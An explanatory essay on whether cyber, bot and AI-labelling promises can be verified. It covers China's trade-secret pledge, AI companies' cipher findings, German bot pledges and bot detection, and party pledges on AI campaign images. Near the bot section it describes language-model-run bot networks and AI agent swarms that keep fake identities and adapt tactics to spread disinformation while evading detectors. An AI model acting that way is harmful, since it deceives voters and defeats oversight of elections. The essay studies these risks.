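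By 2018 the official view had hardened. The US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, reported in November that China was still conducting and supporting hacking into American companies' commercial networks. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, had examined the United States, Germany and Australia in its September paper, *Hacking for Ca$h*. It thought China had probably concluded that other governments would tolerate theft if the hackers were more selective and better hidden.

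The Trade Representative was not neutral, because his findings were the legal basis for President Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. But prosecutors had also described specific thefts. In 2017 they charged three employees of a Chinese security company with stealing designs from Trimble, an American firm that was developing a way to make location data on phones and tablets more accurate. The theft took place around January 2016, a few months after the promise, and the product was plainly commercial. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, although private researchers had linked the company to China's Ministry of State Security.

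In December 2018 prosecutors did accuse the state. They charged two men with working alongside that ministry to hack companies that manage other businesses' computer systems, which gave the hackers access to the clients' networks too. American and British officials said this campaign had broken China's promise.

Few of the publicly known intrusions are clear breaches, however. Many of the stolen designs were for products that armies also want, such as aircraft parts and computer chips, and Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may have classed such thefts as national security work. The Trump administration made that reading easier by arguing that economic security was part of national security. Burke also mentions that Xi may have seen the promise as a personal one to Obama, which lapsed when Obama left office. Chinese theft of commercial secrets very likely continued after 2016, at a lower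 volume than in 2013, but it is much harder to show in individual cases that the state ordered the theft to benefit a company.

The American measures had some effect, though the indictments put hardly anyone in prison. One exception was Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom Canadian police arrested and who pleaded guilty in 2016 to his part in stealing military aircraft designs. The charges against the five officers showed Beijing that American investigators could identify individual hackers, and the threat of sanctions meant that identification could bring economic penalties. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, thought that embarrassment, indictments and the sanctions threat had all contributed to the decline. The timing supports him, though his firm had a commercial interest in saying so.

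The tariffs of 2018 probably weakened this incentive. The United States imposed them over many complaints besides hacking, so China could not have avoided them just by restraining its hackers. China therefore had less to lose if the pact collapsed, and only a higher chance of detection would have made it keep its promise.

### The United Nations norm and Volt Typhoon

At the same summit, Obama and Xi welcomed a report that a United Nations group of government experts had finished that July. The experts came from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had agreed on voluntary norms for peacetime. One is that a state should not use hacking to intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid or water supply.

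This norm is easier to check than the promise about trade secrets, because it concerns damage rather than motives. When hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine in December 2015, Ukraine noticed at once, although it took until 2020 for American prosecutors to charge the Russian military intelligence officers they held responsible.

But the norm does not mention preparations for an attack. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon was inside the networks of infrastructure operators in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The following February, American agencies said the group had kept access to some victims in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors for at least five years. The intruders mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, so there was little malware to find.

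The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The targets support this conclusion, since a water company holds few secrets that would justify five years of effort. China denied involvement, and Chinese government analysts said the United States had invented Volt Typhoon.

Even if the American account is right, China may not have broken the norm, because nobody has shown that the group damaged anything. The Geneva Protocol similarly did not ban stockpiles of gas. If the hackers did use their access, they would probably do so during a war, when the peacetime norm would no longer apply.

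Preparations of this kind also began before the norm. SANS (2014), a training organisation for security specialists, summarised evidence that one of the five indicted Chinese officers had entered the network of a utility in the northeastern United States, copied schematics and looked for the systems that regulate the flow of natural gas.

In 2025 the members of the United Nations agreed to set up a permanent forum on these norms. It works by consensus and has no power to investigate a breach.

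American officials were not counting on Chinese restraint by the end of 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials feared China would steal American AI companies' research on code-breaking. The 2015 promise would not forbid such a theft, because stealing a way to read other countries' messages is spying for national security.

### Broken ciphers

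On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, published a joint statement about this research. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the ciphers, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

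A hacker who enters a network has to touch the victim's machines, and may leave traces there. Someone who can break a cipher needs only a copy of the encrypted messages, taken perhaps from a cable or a satellite link, and can decipher them at home. The victim's computers record nothing unusual. (Forging a digital signature is different, because the forgery itself may later come to light.)

The victim may still notice that a rival seems to know too much, but a careful eavesdropper can supply another explanation. In the Second World War, Britain read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Before attacking a supply convoy it had found this way, it often flew a reconnaissance plane within sight of the crew. The public learned about the code-breaking only in the 1970s. If two rivals promised not to read each other's messages, the chance of detecting a breach would be close to zero,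 so in the small model the promise would be worth very little.

Anthropic and OpenAI made no such promise. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, starting with the most critical.

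Outsiders will be able to check part of the last commitment. Anyone who connects to a public server can see which kinds of encryption it supports, so by July 2027 anyone can test whether the companies' websites, though not their internal systems, have changed over. Researchers can also test the safeguards on commercial models by asking for help in attacking a cipher. Only someone inside the companies could check the internal models or find out who has seen the findings.

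Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the research has stopped. A Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. Anthropic had reportedly been holding off since October, and Google since November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and argues that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Any pause would be hard to verify because a model that is good at number theory can work on ciphers without special equipment.

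The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Outsiders can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. Publishing the December findings in the same detail might have helped criminals, so the secrecy is reasonable, but the public has to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are.

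A company could prove that it had broken a cipher, without revealing how, by deciphering a message that an outsider had encrypted, but no such test could prove that it had never deciphered anyone else's messages.

Foreign governments have more reason to worry about the NSA, which protects American systems but also eavesdrops on other countries. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, and the joint statement does not say what the government may do with them. According to the Reuters story, the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result and require security clearances for sensitive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such findings. Such rules might keep the methods from criminals and China, but they would also give the NSA early access to weaknesses it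 could exploit unnoticed.

Moving to new ciphers protects messages better than any promise about the old ones, because it leaves an eavesdropper less to read. But it does not protect messages that someone has already recorded, which will stay in the old encryption for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

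## German parties' promise not to use social bots in 2017

A *social bot* is a software-run social media account that appears to belong to a person. It might post slogans or repeat other accounts' messages to make a party look more popular than it is. Automated accounts that don't pose as people, such as one that tweets the chimes of Big Ben, are not social bots.

In October 2016, eleven months before a national election, Chancellor Angela Merkel asked Germany's parties not to use social bots. Her Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left all said publicly that they would not, according to *Junk News and Bots during the German Federal Presidency Election* (Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard, 2017).

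Unlike the other parties, the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party opposed to immigration, was at first open to using social bots. The English memo by Neudert and colleagues quotes it as saying it would "consider" using them. The German version, *Junk News und Bots bei der Bundespräsidentenwahl 2017* (2017), quotes it more strongly, as saying it would "of course" include them in its campaign strategy. The AfD soon distanced itself from this, but accounts differ on whether it then joined the other parties in ruling out bots. A November 2016 Reuters story, published by VOA as *Merkel Fears Social Bots May Manipulate German Election*, reported that all of Germany's parties had ruled them out, and Goethe-Institut's *Social Bots* explicitly includes the AfD. But the journal *Science*, quoted in Oxford Internet Institute's *Lisa-Maria Neudert provides expert commentary for Germany's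 Digital Agenda Committee* (2019), reported that every major party except the AfD had agreed to Merkel's request.

In January 2017 the SPD's leaders chose Martin Schulz as their candidate for chancellor. He said he would ask all parties to agree to a "fairness pact" and that bots and fake news about candidates had to be stopped, according to battlefordsNOW's *Merkel challenger wants 'fairness' pact in German election*.

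The parties' statements did not provide for monitoring or penalties. German law did not forbid bots either, so a party that broke its promise risked little more than embarrassment.

### What researchers found on Twitter

Three studies looked for bots around German votes in 2017.

| Vote | Tweets collected | How the researchers identified bots | Accounts identified | Share of the tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
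| Federal president, February | 121,582 | At least 50 posts a day | 22 | 4.9% |
| State parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, May | 182,995 | Software, then checks by two people | 61 | 0.2% |
| National parliament (Bundestag), September | 984,713 | At least 50 posts a day | 92 | 7.4% |

Neudert and her colleagues at Oxford ran the February and September studies. They collected tweets with hashtags about the parties, the candidates and the vote, and counted an account as highly automated if it used at least one of these hashtags 50 times a day on average. They concluded that bots had played a minor part in both votes. The February vote was an unpromising target because the public doesn't elect Germany's president.

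North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, was a better test. Brachten, Stieglitz and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies and Influence of Social Bots in a 2017 German state election*, examined 33,481 accounts that had tweeted about the campaign. They combined a bot-detection program with a checklist of features such as posting frequency and profile picture, and counted an account as a bot only if two people who inspected it agreed. The 61 bots they found sent 336 tweets. Other users retweeted only three of the bots, at most six times each. The busiest bot supported the AfD, but the bots as a group did not promote any party.

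The two methods would have identified different accounts as bots. The busiest account in the North Rhine-Westphalia data, which belonged to people associated with the Pirate Party, posted 680 tweets in 29 days, or about 23 a day, so by the Oxford rule that campaign had no bots. The busiest account that Brachten and colleagues did count as a bot sent 96 tweets in the same period.

Identifying bots by a limit of 50 posts a day misses slower bots, as Neudert and colleagues acknowledged, and also flags people who post often. Gallwitz (2020), in *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a statement to a Bundestag commission, named a member of the Bundestag and a television meteorologist who regularly exceeded the limit. The 92 accounts in the September study averaged 79 tweets a day, which a person could manage by retweeting every twelve minutes from morning to night.

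### Whose bots were they?

*Junk News and Bots during the German Parliamentary Election* (2017), the Oxford team's September memo, concluded that most of the bots served the AfD. The 92 accounts produced 15 per cent of the tweets with AfD hashtags, about twice their share of the tweets with CDU/CSU or SPD hashtags. But a party's opponents also use its name as a hashtag, and the same researchers had warned in their memo on the presidential vote that hashtags are little guide to a user's politics.

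A bot that clearly supports the AfD may be run by supporters rather than the party, since some supporters organised their own campaigns. DFRLab's *#BotSpot* (2017) describes far-right users who coordinated attacks on *Der Spiegel* after the magazine reported on their methods. The activist group Reconquista Germanica declared a "war of memes" on the government and, according to the magazine, used bots to help the AfD.

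Foreigners were also involved. *Make Germany Great Again* (2017), a study by the London think tank ISD and the London School of Economics, found that a network of bots based in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod had promoted pro-AfD images. Far-right Americans advised German activists on creating fake accounts. A prankster or a rival could also run crude bots in a party's name to embarrass it. Simon Hegelich, a political data scientist who briefed Merkel's party on the subject, told Reuters he did not rule out such attempts to discredit parties.

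Parties can therefore benefit from bots without running any, and can quietly encourage the people who do. Xi Jinping's promise not to "knowingly" support the theft of trade secrets left a similar gap. If the other parties held the AfD responsible for every bot that supported it, they would punish it for strangers' actions and give its enemies a reason to build more such bots. To hold it responsible only for bots it had ordered or paid for, they would need evidence that tweets don't contain, such as an invoice or a contractor's testimony.

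A promise not to use bots also doesn't cover fake accounts that people run by hand, known as *sockpuppets*. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) reports that journalists found a network of these accounts inflating the response to AfD politicians' tweets. Sockpuppets mislead voters in the same way as bots, but a party that ran them could truthfully say it had used no bots.

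All three studies covered Twitter, which relatively few Germans used. Facebook was by far the most important social network in the country, and outsiders could not monitor large parts of it, according to Democracy Reporting International's *No Alarm, but Long-Term Concerns*. Die PARTEI, a satirical party, found that a network of automated accounts had been steering at least 31 secret pro-AfD groups there. Nobody knows how many similar networks went unnoticed. Facebook and Twitter could have helped, because they can see which devices and addresses control an account. But TAB, the Bundestag's office of technology assessment, could not persuade either company to take part when it interviewed 25 experts for a study of social bots.

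### Abstaining from something of little use

The parties may have kept their promise because bots were not worth using. Brachten and colleagues suggest that in a German-language regional campaign, the costs of using bots may have outweighed any influence they had. At a Bundestag hearing in January 2017, Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the danger negligible because so few Germans used Twitter. Hegelich thought that bots could in theory have a considerable effect by pushing subjects into lists of trending topics, but he admitted that this was extremely hard to demonstrate.

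In the small model, this means that *t*, the payoff from cheating alone, was barely higher than *c*, the payoff when everyone abstains. Exposure would also have been embarrassing, especially for parties that had just condemned bots in public. A party in that position will keep its promise even if the chance of detection is tiny. The AfD had even less need of artificial popularity than the others, since by November 2016 it had more than 300,000 likes on Facebook, against 240,000 for the CDU and SPD together. (If some of those likes were fake, of course, the comparison proves the opposite.)

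The low bot numbers in 2017 are therefore weak evidence that such a promise can restrain anyone. A party that expected bots to win it a close election would have been much more tempted to break its promise, and the other parties could have done little about it in time. The Oxford team managed to publish its September results five days before the vote, but identifying whoever was behind the 92 accounts would have taken much longer.

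### How a program recognises a bot

For several years most researchers relied on Botometer (originally BotOrNot), a program from Indiana University. Its developers trained it on tens of thousands of Twitter accounts already labelled "human" or "bot" to find which of more than 1,000 features distinguished the two, such as how often an account posts or how old it is. It then gave any new account a score between 0 and 1. Researchers usually chose a threshold and counted every account that scored above it as a bot.

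In one study that used Botometer, Keller and Klinger concluded that the share of bots among the Twitter followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent during the 2017 campaign. The higher figure would mean about 83,000 bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts they already knew to be human or bots, including those of members of the Bundestag and the US Congress, and bots that mostly identified themselves as bots. They ran it every day for three months in 2019 and weighted the results to represent a population with 15 per cent bots. At the threshold of 0.76 that Keller and Klinger had used, 41 per cent of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80 per cent of the bots. When the humans in the test were all German politicians, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 90 per cent of the bots.

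The scores also changed from day to day, and over the three months 27 per cent of the bots in the largest group were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might really have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the program had wrongly flagged and found that only one had automated her account, to forward her Facebook posts to Twitter. They expected the program to do worse in practice, because bots built to deceive people won't be labelled as bots.

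When bots are rare, even a much better test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a test catches 90 per cent of the bots but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human accounts. It flags 90 of the 100 bots and 495 of the 9,900 human accounts, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who counted the flagged accounts would report that almost 6 per cent of accounts were bots, and would report 5 per cent even if there were none.

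A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is realistic, since Botometer wrongly flagged about one German politician in twenty as a bot. The 90 per cent catch rate is generous, since Botometer caught only 10 per cent of the bots in the German comparison. At that rate, the test would flag 10 bots and 495 people.

Such a test could hardly show whether a party had kept its promise. Any party with thousands of followers would have hundreds of flagged followers, whether or not it had cheated. In the small model, a pledge depends on the gap between *p*, the chance that a cheater triggers an alarm, and *q*, the chance that an honest party does. If the alarm is "some of this party's followers look like bots", both are close to 1, so there is almost no gap.

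### A search for a single bot

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports a repeat of Keller and Klinger's analysis, run in May 2019 with the same threshold. This time Botometer classified 270,572 of the parties' 521,991 followers, or 52 per cent, as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil took 109 of these accounts at regular intervals from the ranked list, checked their posts, timing and conversations with other users by hand, and found that none was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, which was enough to give a new account a score near the maximum. Another account belonged to a local branch of the CDU that often shared its own Facebook and Instagram posts.

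They also objected to the logic of such studies. To decide whether an ambiguous account is more likely to be a bot or a person, a program needs an assumption about how common bots are. Researchers in effect make that assumption when they choose a threshold, so a researcher who expects many bots can set a low threshold and then find many. Botometer's estimates of the chance that an account was automated were based on the assumption that 15 per cent of accounts were bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, that figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

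Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of bots among the parties' followers was zero. Their sample supports a weaker conclusion, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.7 per cent, or some 7,300 bots among the flagged accounts. They did not inspect the accounts that Botometer had rated as human, and a person reading old tweets may miss a well-disguised bot. But they showed convincingly that Keller and Klinger's figure of 9.9 per cent did not measure anything the parties had done.

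Politicians have made false accusations of bot use without relying on any software. In February 2020 the SPD group in North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament said the AfD was attacking it with "fake bots" that used pictures of dogs. Gallwitz found no such accounts interacting with the group on Twitter and, on Facebook, only one critical comment from a user with a dog picture. The group gave him no further evidence when he asked.

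### Bots that can hold a conversation

Botometer no longer works as it originally did. According to *Botometer X Python API*, a note from its developers at OSoMe, the program has mainly offered stored scores since 2024, based on Twitter data from before June 2023. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* can still calculate new scores, but users have to supply the data themselves.

Bots have also changed. In his 2020 statement to the Bundestag commission, Gallwitz said that chatbots were far from being able to hold a meaningful political discussion, and that Twitter could easily catch them because they would keep repeating the same sentences. He was right about the chatbots of the time, but AI language models can now write fluently on almost any subject, argue about the day's news and phrase every post differently.

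*TRACE-Bot* (2026), which proposes a new detector, argues that bots of this kind undermine the assumptions behind older methods, for instance that a bot's behaviour changes little over time. As a result, leading detectors perform notably worse. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an experiment called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of bots run by a language model. Programs that try to recognise machine-written text help somewhat, but they judge one message at a time and are unreliable on short posts in several languages.

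Looking for coordination seems more promising. A single account can pass for a person, but a network has to push a common message to be useful, and that may leave a pattern across many accounts. *TeleTwin* simulates discussion on the messaging service Telegram to test methods that search for such patterns. Researchers know which channels in a simulation are coordinated, so they avoid the doubtful labels that caused errors in Botometer. The results will apply to real campaigns only to the extent that real operators behave like the simulated ones. Operators can also adapt. Many accounts posting the same content at the same moment used to be a sign of coordination, but language models make that easy to avoid.

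Party members legitimately organise campaigns and share slogans, so coordinated posting does not prove that accounts are bots. Investigators would still have to show that the accounts were fake and that a party had ordered them.

It is unclear how common the most advanced networks are. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that maintain consistent identities, share information and adjust their tactics to the responses they get. According to the paper, the components already exist, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Such swarms would be hard to find, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

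Language models may also make leaks less likely. A party that wanted thousands of convincing fake accounts in 2017 would have needed many people to write for them, any of whom could have talked to a journalist. A few trusted staff could now run such an operation.

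## Parties' promises about AI-made campaign material, 2024 to 2026

Once AI image generators became cheap and easy to use, European parties began using AI-made images in their campaigns, and in 2024 they began making promises about it. Most of these promises concern pictures and videos that a party publishes under its own name, whereas a social bot hides who is speaking. Anyone can see this material, but outsiders often can't tell how the party made it.

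### What parties and companies promised

International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) has space for each of the ten European political parties, which are EU-level alliances of national parties, to sign. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, wrote it with those parties and the European Commission. Signatories promise not to fake or deceptively alter depictions of candidates or officials, with or without AI, and to use AI-generated content only "when clearly labelled". They also promise not to use fake accounts or bots. The code is voluntary and sets no penalties, but signatories agree to cooperate with journalists and researchers who monitor them.

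On 22 December 2024, two months before an early national election, Germany's CDU, CSU, SPD, Greens, Free Democrats (FDP) and Left agreed on a fairness pact, according to the Bundestag's research service. The text, SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), commits them to marking all AI-generated pictures, video and sound with the words "KI-generierter Inhalt" (AI-generated content), in a form that nobody can overlook or detach. They also promised not to use *deepfakes*, realistic AI fakes of real people, to make rivals appear to say things they had not said. A party that suspected a breach was to raise it through the parties' managers. The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024) reports that the AfD was not involved and that the BSW, a new left-wing populist party, refused to sign.

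In 2025, Austrian parties promised not to make or spread false, misleading or demeaning AI material, according to the text published by the liberal party NEOS (2025).

None of these texts commits a party to giving up AI. A complete ban would be simple to write but almost impossible to police, because nobody can reliably recognise AI-written text. A promise not to deceive is easier to check, at least when the fake shows a real person, because a politician who never spoke the words in a video can say so, whatever software produced them. A promise to label AI material is harder to check, because a party can break it with an innocent-looking, unlabelled photograph of a nurse who doesn't exist.

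At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, technology companies made a promise that, unlike the parties' promises, mainly concerned other people's use of their products. Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X. The text, AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. It excludes research models and models meant mainly for business customers. The promises were worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them: "through 2024", the companies would work towards marking AI content, seek to detect deceptive material on their platforms and address it "appropriately".

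### Unlabelled images in the French campaigns of 2024

In *Artificial Elections*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and official social media accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June 2024. The period covered the European election and most of the campaign for the snap parliamentary election that followed. Three investigators looked for signs of AI, then ran each suspicious image through two detection tools and a reverse image search. They counted a post only if all the checks agreed, so they probably missed some AI images but had few false positives.

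Investigators found 51 posts with AI images, none of which the party or the platform had labelled. Three parties on the far right and nationalist right published nearly all of them: Reconquête (33), Les Patriotes (9) and National Rally (7). The investigators found no AI images from most parties.

Romano and colleagues say these posts are at odds with the code of conduct, but it is less clear that the parties had promised to follow it. The code binds the European alliances and "any member parties signing up to it", and only a few national parties signed, according to the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025). National Rally belonged to the Identity and Democracy alliance. On the day of the signing ceremony, Euronews (2024) reported that the alliance had not signed but wanted to join. The next day, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported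 that it would not. The Commission later reported that all the European alliances had signed, so Identity and Democracy probably did so after the ceremony.

If so, Identity and Democracy is the clearest case of a broken promise. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) found dozens of AI images in the alliance's posts, only one of them labelled. Many showed migrants "invading" Europe. But DFRLab's count goes back to autumn 2023, and the alliance didn't make its promise until April 2024, so the earlier images didn't break it. Matteo Salvini, the leader of the alliance's Italian member party, Lega, was still posting AI images in the last weeks of the campaign, including one of a pregnant man that had 612,000 views.

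The Commission reports that researchers and fact-checkers found at least 131 pieces of undeclared AI content across the EU during the campaign, and traced much of it to five parties in France, Belgium and Italy. Highly manipulative deepfakes were rare, so parties mostly avoided the worst kind of fake while ignoring the rule on labels. Nobody knows how many would have made deepfakes without the code.

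### A promise to label in Germany

The German election of February 2025 allows a better comparison, because some parties had promised to label AI images and others had not. In *A new face of political advertising*, Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025) collected everything the main parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the last six weeks of the campaign. They judged 68 images to be entirely AI-generated, and none of these had a label in the picture or the accompanying text.

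The AfD, which had promised nothing, published 39 of the 68 images. The CSU, which had signed the pact, published eight. If the researchers judged those images correctly, the CSU broke its promise eight times in six weeks. Another 13 came from the SPD's youth organisation, the Jusos. The pact doesn't mention youth organisations, so the SPD could argue that it had kept its word.

Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, portray the parties that signed more favourably. They examined Facebook and Instagram posts from 37 German parties in the last four weeks and found nearly 1,000 AI images and videos on about 400 accounts, including those of candidates and local branches. The established major parties disclosed their use of AI more often than the AfD or the minor parties did. The pact may have caused some of this difference. But large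 parties attract more attention from journalists and have more to lose from a scandal, so they might have labelled more of their images even without it.

Estimates of how much AI material the AfD used also vary widely. Geise and colleagues found AI images in nearly half of its Instagram posts. Democracy Reporting International found AI content in about 7 per cent of posts by the party's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and CeMAS, a German research centre on extremism, found it in 6.5 per cent of the AfD images it examined on X. The three studies looked at different accounts and used different methods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, a party and a rival accusing it of cheating would have trouble agreeing on the numbers.

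In the small model, *p* depends on three steps, which are detection, attribution and response. Detection took trained coders, whose results came out months after the vote. Attribution was trivial for the CSU's images because they appeared on the party's own account. Response was the weakest step, since the pact offered only a conversation between party managers, who were about to negotiate with each other over forming a government.

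### How to tell that a picture came from AI

Geise and colleagues had planned to confirm their coders' judgements with two commercial detection programs that score images from 0 to 1, with higher scores suggesting AI. The programs' median scores were 0.77 and 0.02, so the researchers dropped both and relied on the coders, who looked for signs such as distorted bodies, garbled lettering and unnatural light. This method works only while generators keep making such mistakes. Audits probably also overstate the share of AI images that parties label, because coders may mistake a flawless unlabelled image for a photograph.

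A *watermark* is better evidence. Google's SynthID, for example, adds a pattern to an image that people can't see but software can detect. A *provenance record* is attached to the file and lists which camera or program produced it and what happened to it afterwards, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. The record is more informative than a watermark but easier to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy it.

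A watermark can show that AI was involved, but its absence proves little. Suppose one campaign picture in five comes from AI, half of the AI pictures still have a readable watermark, and real photographs never have one. Any picture with a watermark is then AI-made, but a picture without one still has an 11 per cent chance of being AI-made, compared with 20 per cent before anyone checked. A party that wants to hide its use of AI can also choose a generator that adds no watermark, or run a downloadable model on its own computer and switch the watermark off. Even a perfect watermark identifies only the software, not the person who used it.

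Still, many parties don't try to hide their use of AI. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (AI Forensics, 2026), a follow-up on the French municipal elections of March 2026, found that most of the AI content parties uploaded had no label, even when it carried a watermark such as SynthID. The platforms could have read these watermarks and added labels themselves.

It is hard to know how much the Munich signatories did about AI-made campaign material in 2024. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, compared what the companies reported on three occasions. Eighty-five per cent answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner, but fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's own website, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. On average, their answers covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments. X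 wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" but did not explain what the teams did. The Brennan Center took every claim at face value because the accord gave outsiders no way to check the claims. It recommended that any future accord make the companies pay into a common fund for independent audits.

### Material that no party admits to

A party can also keep fakes off its official accounts and let other people publish them, much as parties could benefit from supporters' bots in 2017. National Rally ran a separate campaign called "L'Europe sans eux" ("Europe without them"), whose website and accounts used AI pictures of Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Romano and colleagues found far fewer such images on the party's official accounts. The campaign's link to the party was public. DFRLab also describes two accounts whose owners had not signed a pledge. One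 belonged to an anonymous X user whose AI images attacked Macron's party, and the other was a TikTok account that published AI-generated songs praising National Rally's lead candidate.

A party can also be blamed for material it did not make. During France's 2026 municipal elections, adverts appeared online with the slogan of a candidate, François Piquemal, next to racist messages. His campaign manager told Euronews (2026) that they had circulated for about four hours during the legal pre-election silence, and that the team was "certain" they had affected the result. She had no way of knowing whether they had, and it is unclear whether the adverts involved AI. But a slogan or logo is weak evidence of who made an advert, and an observer who relied on it here would have punished Piquemal for something his campaign did not do.

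Advert archives help with some of these cases. In Meta's public library of political adverts, DFRLab found that one Identity and Democracy video containing nine AI images had reached 29,406 people. An archive preserves an advert after the campaign withdraws it and shows which account placed it. It does not record how the advertiser made the pictures, and it leaves out ordinary posts, which made up most of the material in the French and German audits. A front organisation can also place an advert under its own name.

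### When campaigns use AI openly

By 2026 AI images had spread well beyond the parties that first used them. AI Forensics found that they were replacing human-made campaign material in France, and named Macron's party, Renaissance, as one of the two heaviest users. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues call the extensive use of AI content by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, a turning point in campaign strategy. In the Netherlands, researchers followed parties and candidates in 30 municipalities before the local elections of March 2026. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports 192 posts with AI visuals in the first ten days, with Geert Wilders's far-right PVV producing the most.

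A label on AI-made material can be too weak to inform anyone. In October 2026, Spain's People's Party released an AI video with only a faint label. An audit that just counted labels would have recorded the video as compliant.

If voters hardly mind AI, labelling it would do a party little harm, and the temptation to break a promise to label, *t* − *c* in the small model, would be small. A German study for the Otto Brenner Stiftung, a trade union foundation, found that most people disapprove of AI in political campaigns, but that their reaction to an image depends mainly on its message. Kruschinski and Votta found that AI posts drew more likes and other responses than ordinary ones, though AI may not have been the reason. Parties often left the label off anyway, which suggests that they expected no penalty at all, or forgot.

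Some images work only if voters don't know they are AI-made. Of the 68 images that Geise and colleagues found, 26 showed invented "ordinary citizens", mostly as supporters of the party's message. Labelling these images would defeat their purpose by revealing that the supporters don't exist. A fake recording of a rival also depends on secrecy. A cartoon of the prime minister as a Roman emperor doesn't need to fool anyone, and a party that wants to use it can refuse to sign a pledge, as the BSW did, or ignore one it has signed.

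### Labelling laws

The EU's AI Act turns part of these promises into a legal duty, which was due to apply from August 2026. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, and companies that offer AI generators must ensure that software can recognise their output as AI-made. Fines can reach €15 million. The French and Dutch audits of early 2026 were too early to test whether the law works.

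The law covers less than the German parties' promises did. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a party could argue that a picture of an invented nurse doesn't count. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a less intrusive notice, which the German advertising agency Die Kavallerie (2026) calls a very soft exception. Campaigns will probably claim that much of their work is satire. The threat of a fine makes a breach more likely to have consequences, but regulators must first detect it.

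American state laws regulating election deepfakes have faced constitutional challenges on free-speech grounds. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case brought by the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris, a federal judge blocked most of a California law in 2024 and struck it down in 2025. The law banned certain deceptive election content and required parodies to carry a label in letters so large that it would have filled the screen on some videos. The judge also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A voluntary promise avoids these objections, since a party is free to limit its own speech.

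Under proposals made in Britain in 2026, the parties would agree common standards among themselves, while the Electoral Commission, the independent elections regulator, planned an alert system. Agreed standards would at least settle in advance what counts as a breach. Alerts could help with timing, which was why the academic audits failed, but they would have to be fast, because the adverts in Piquemal's name were gone after four hours.

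## Promises not to use AI for covert persuasion

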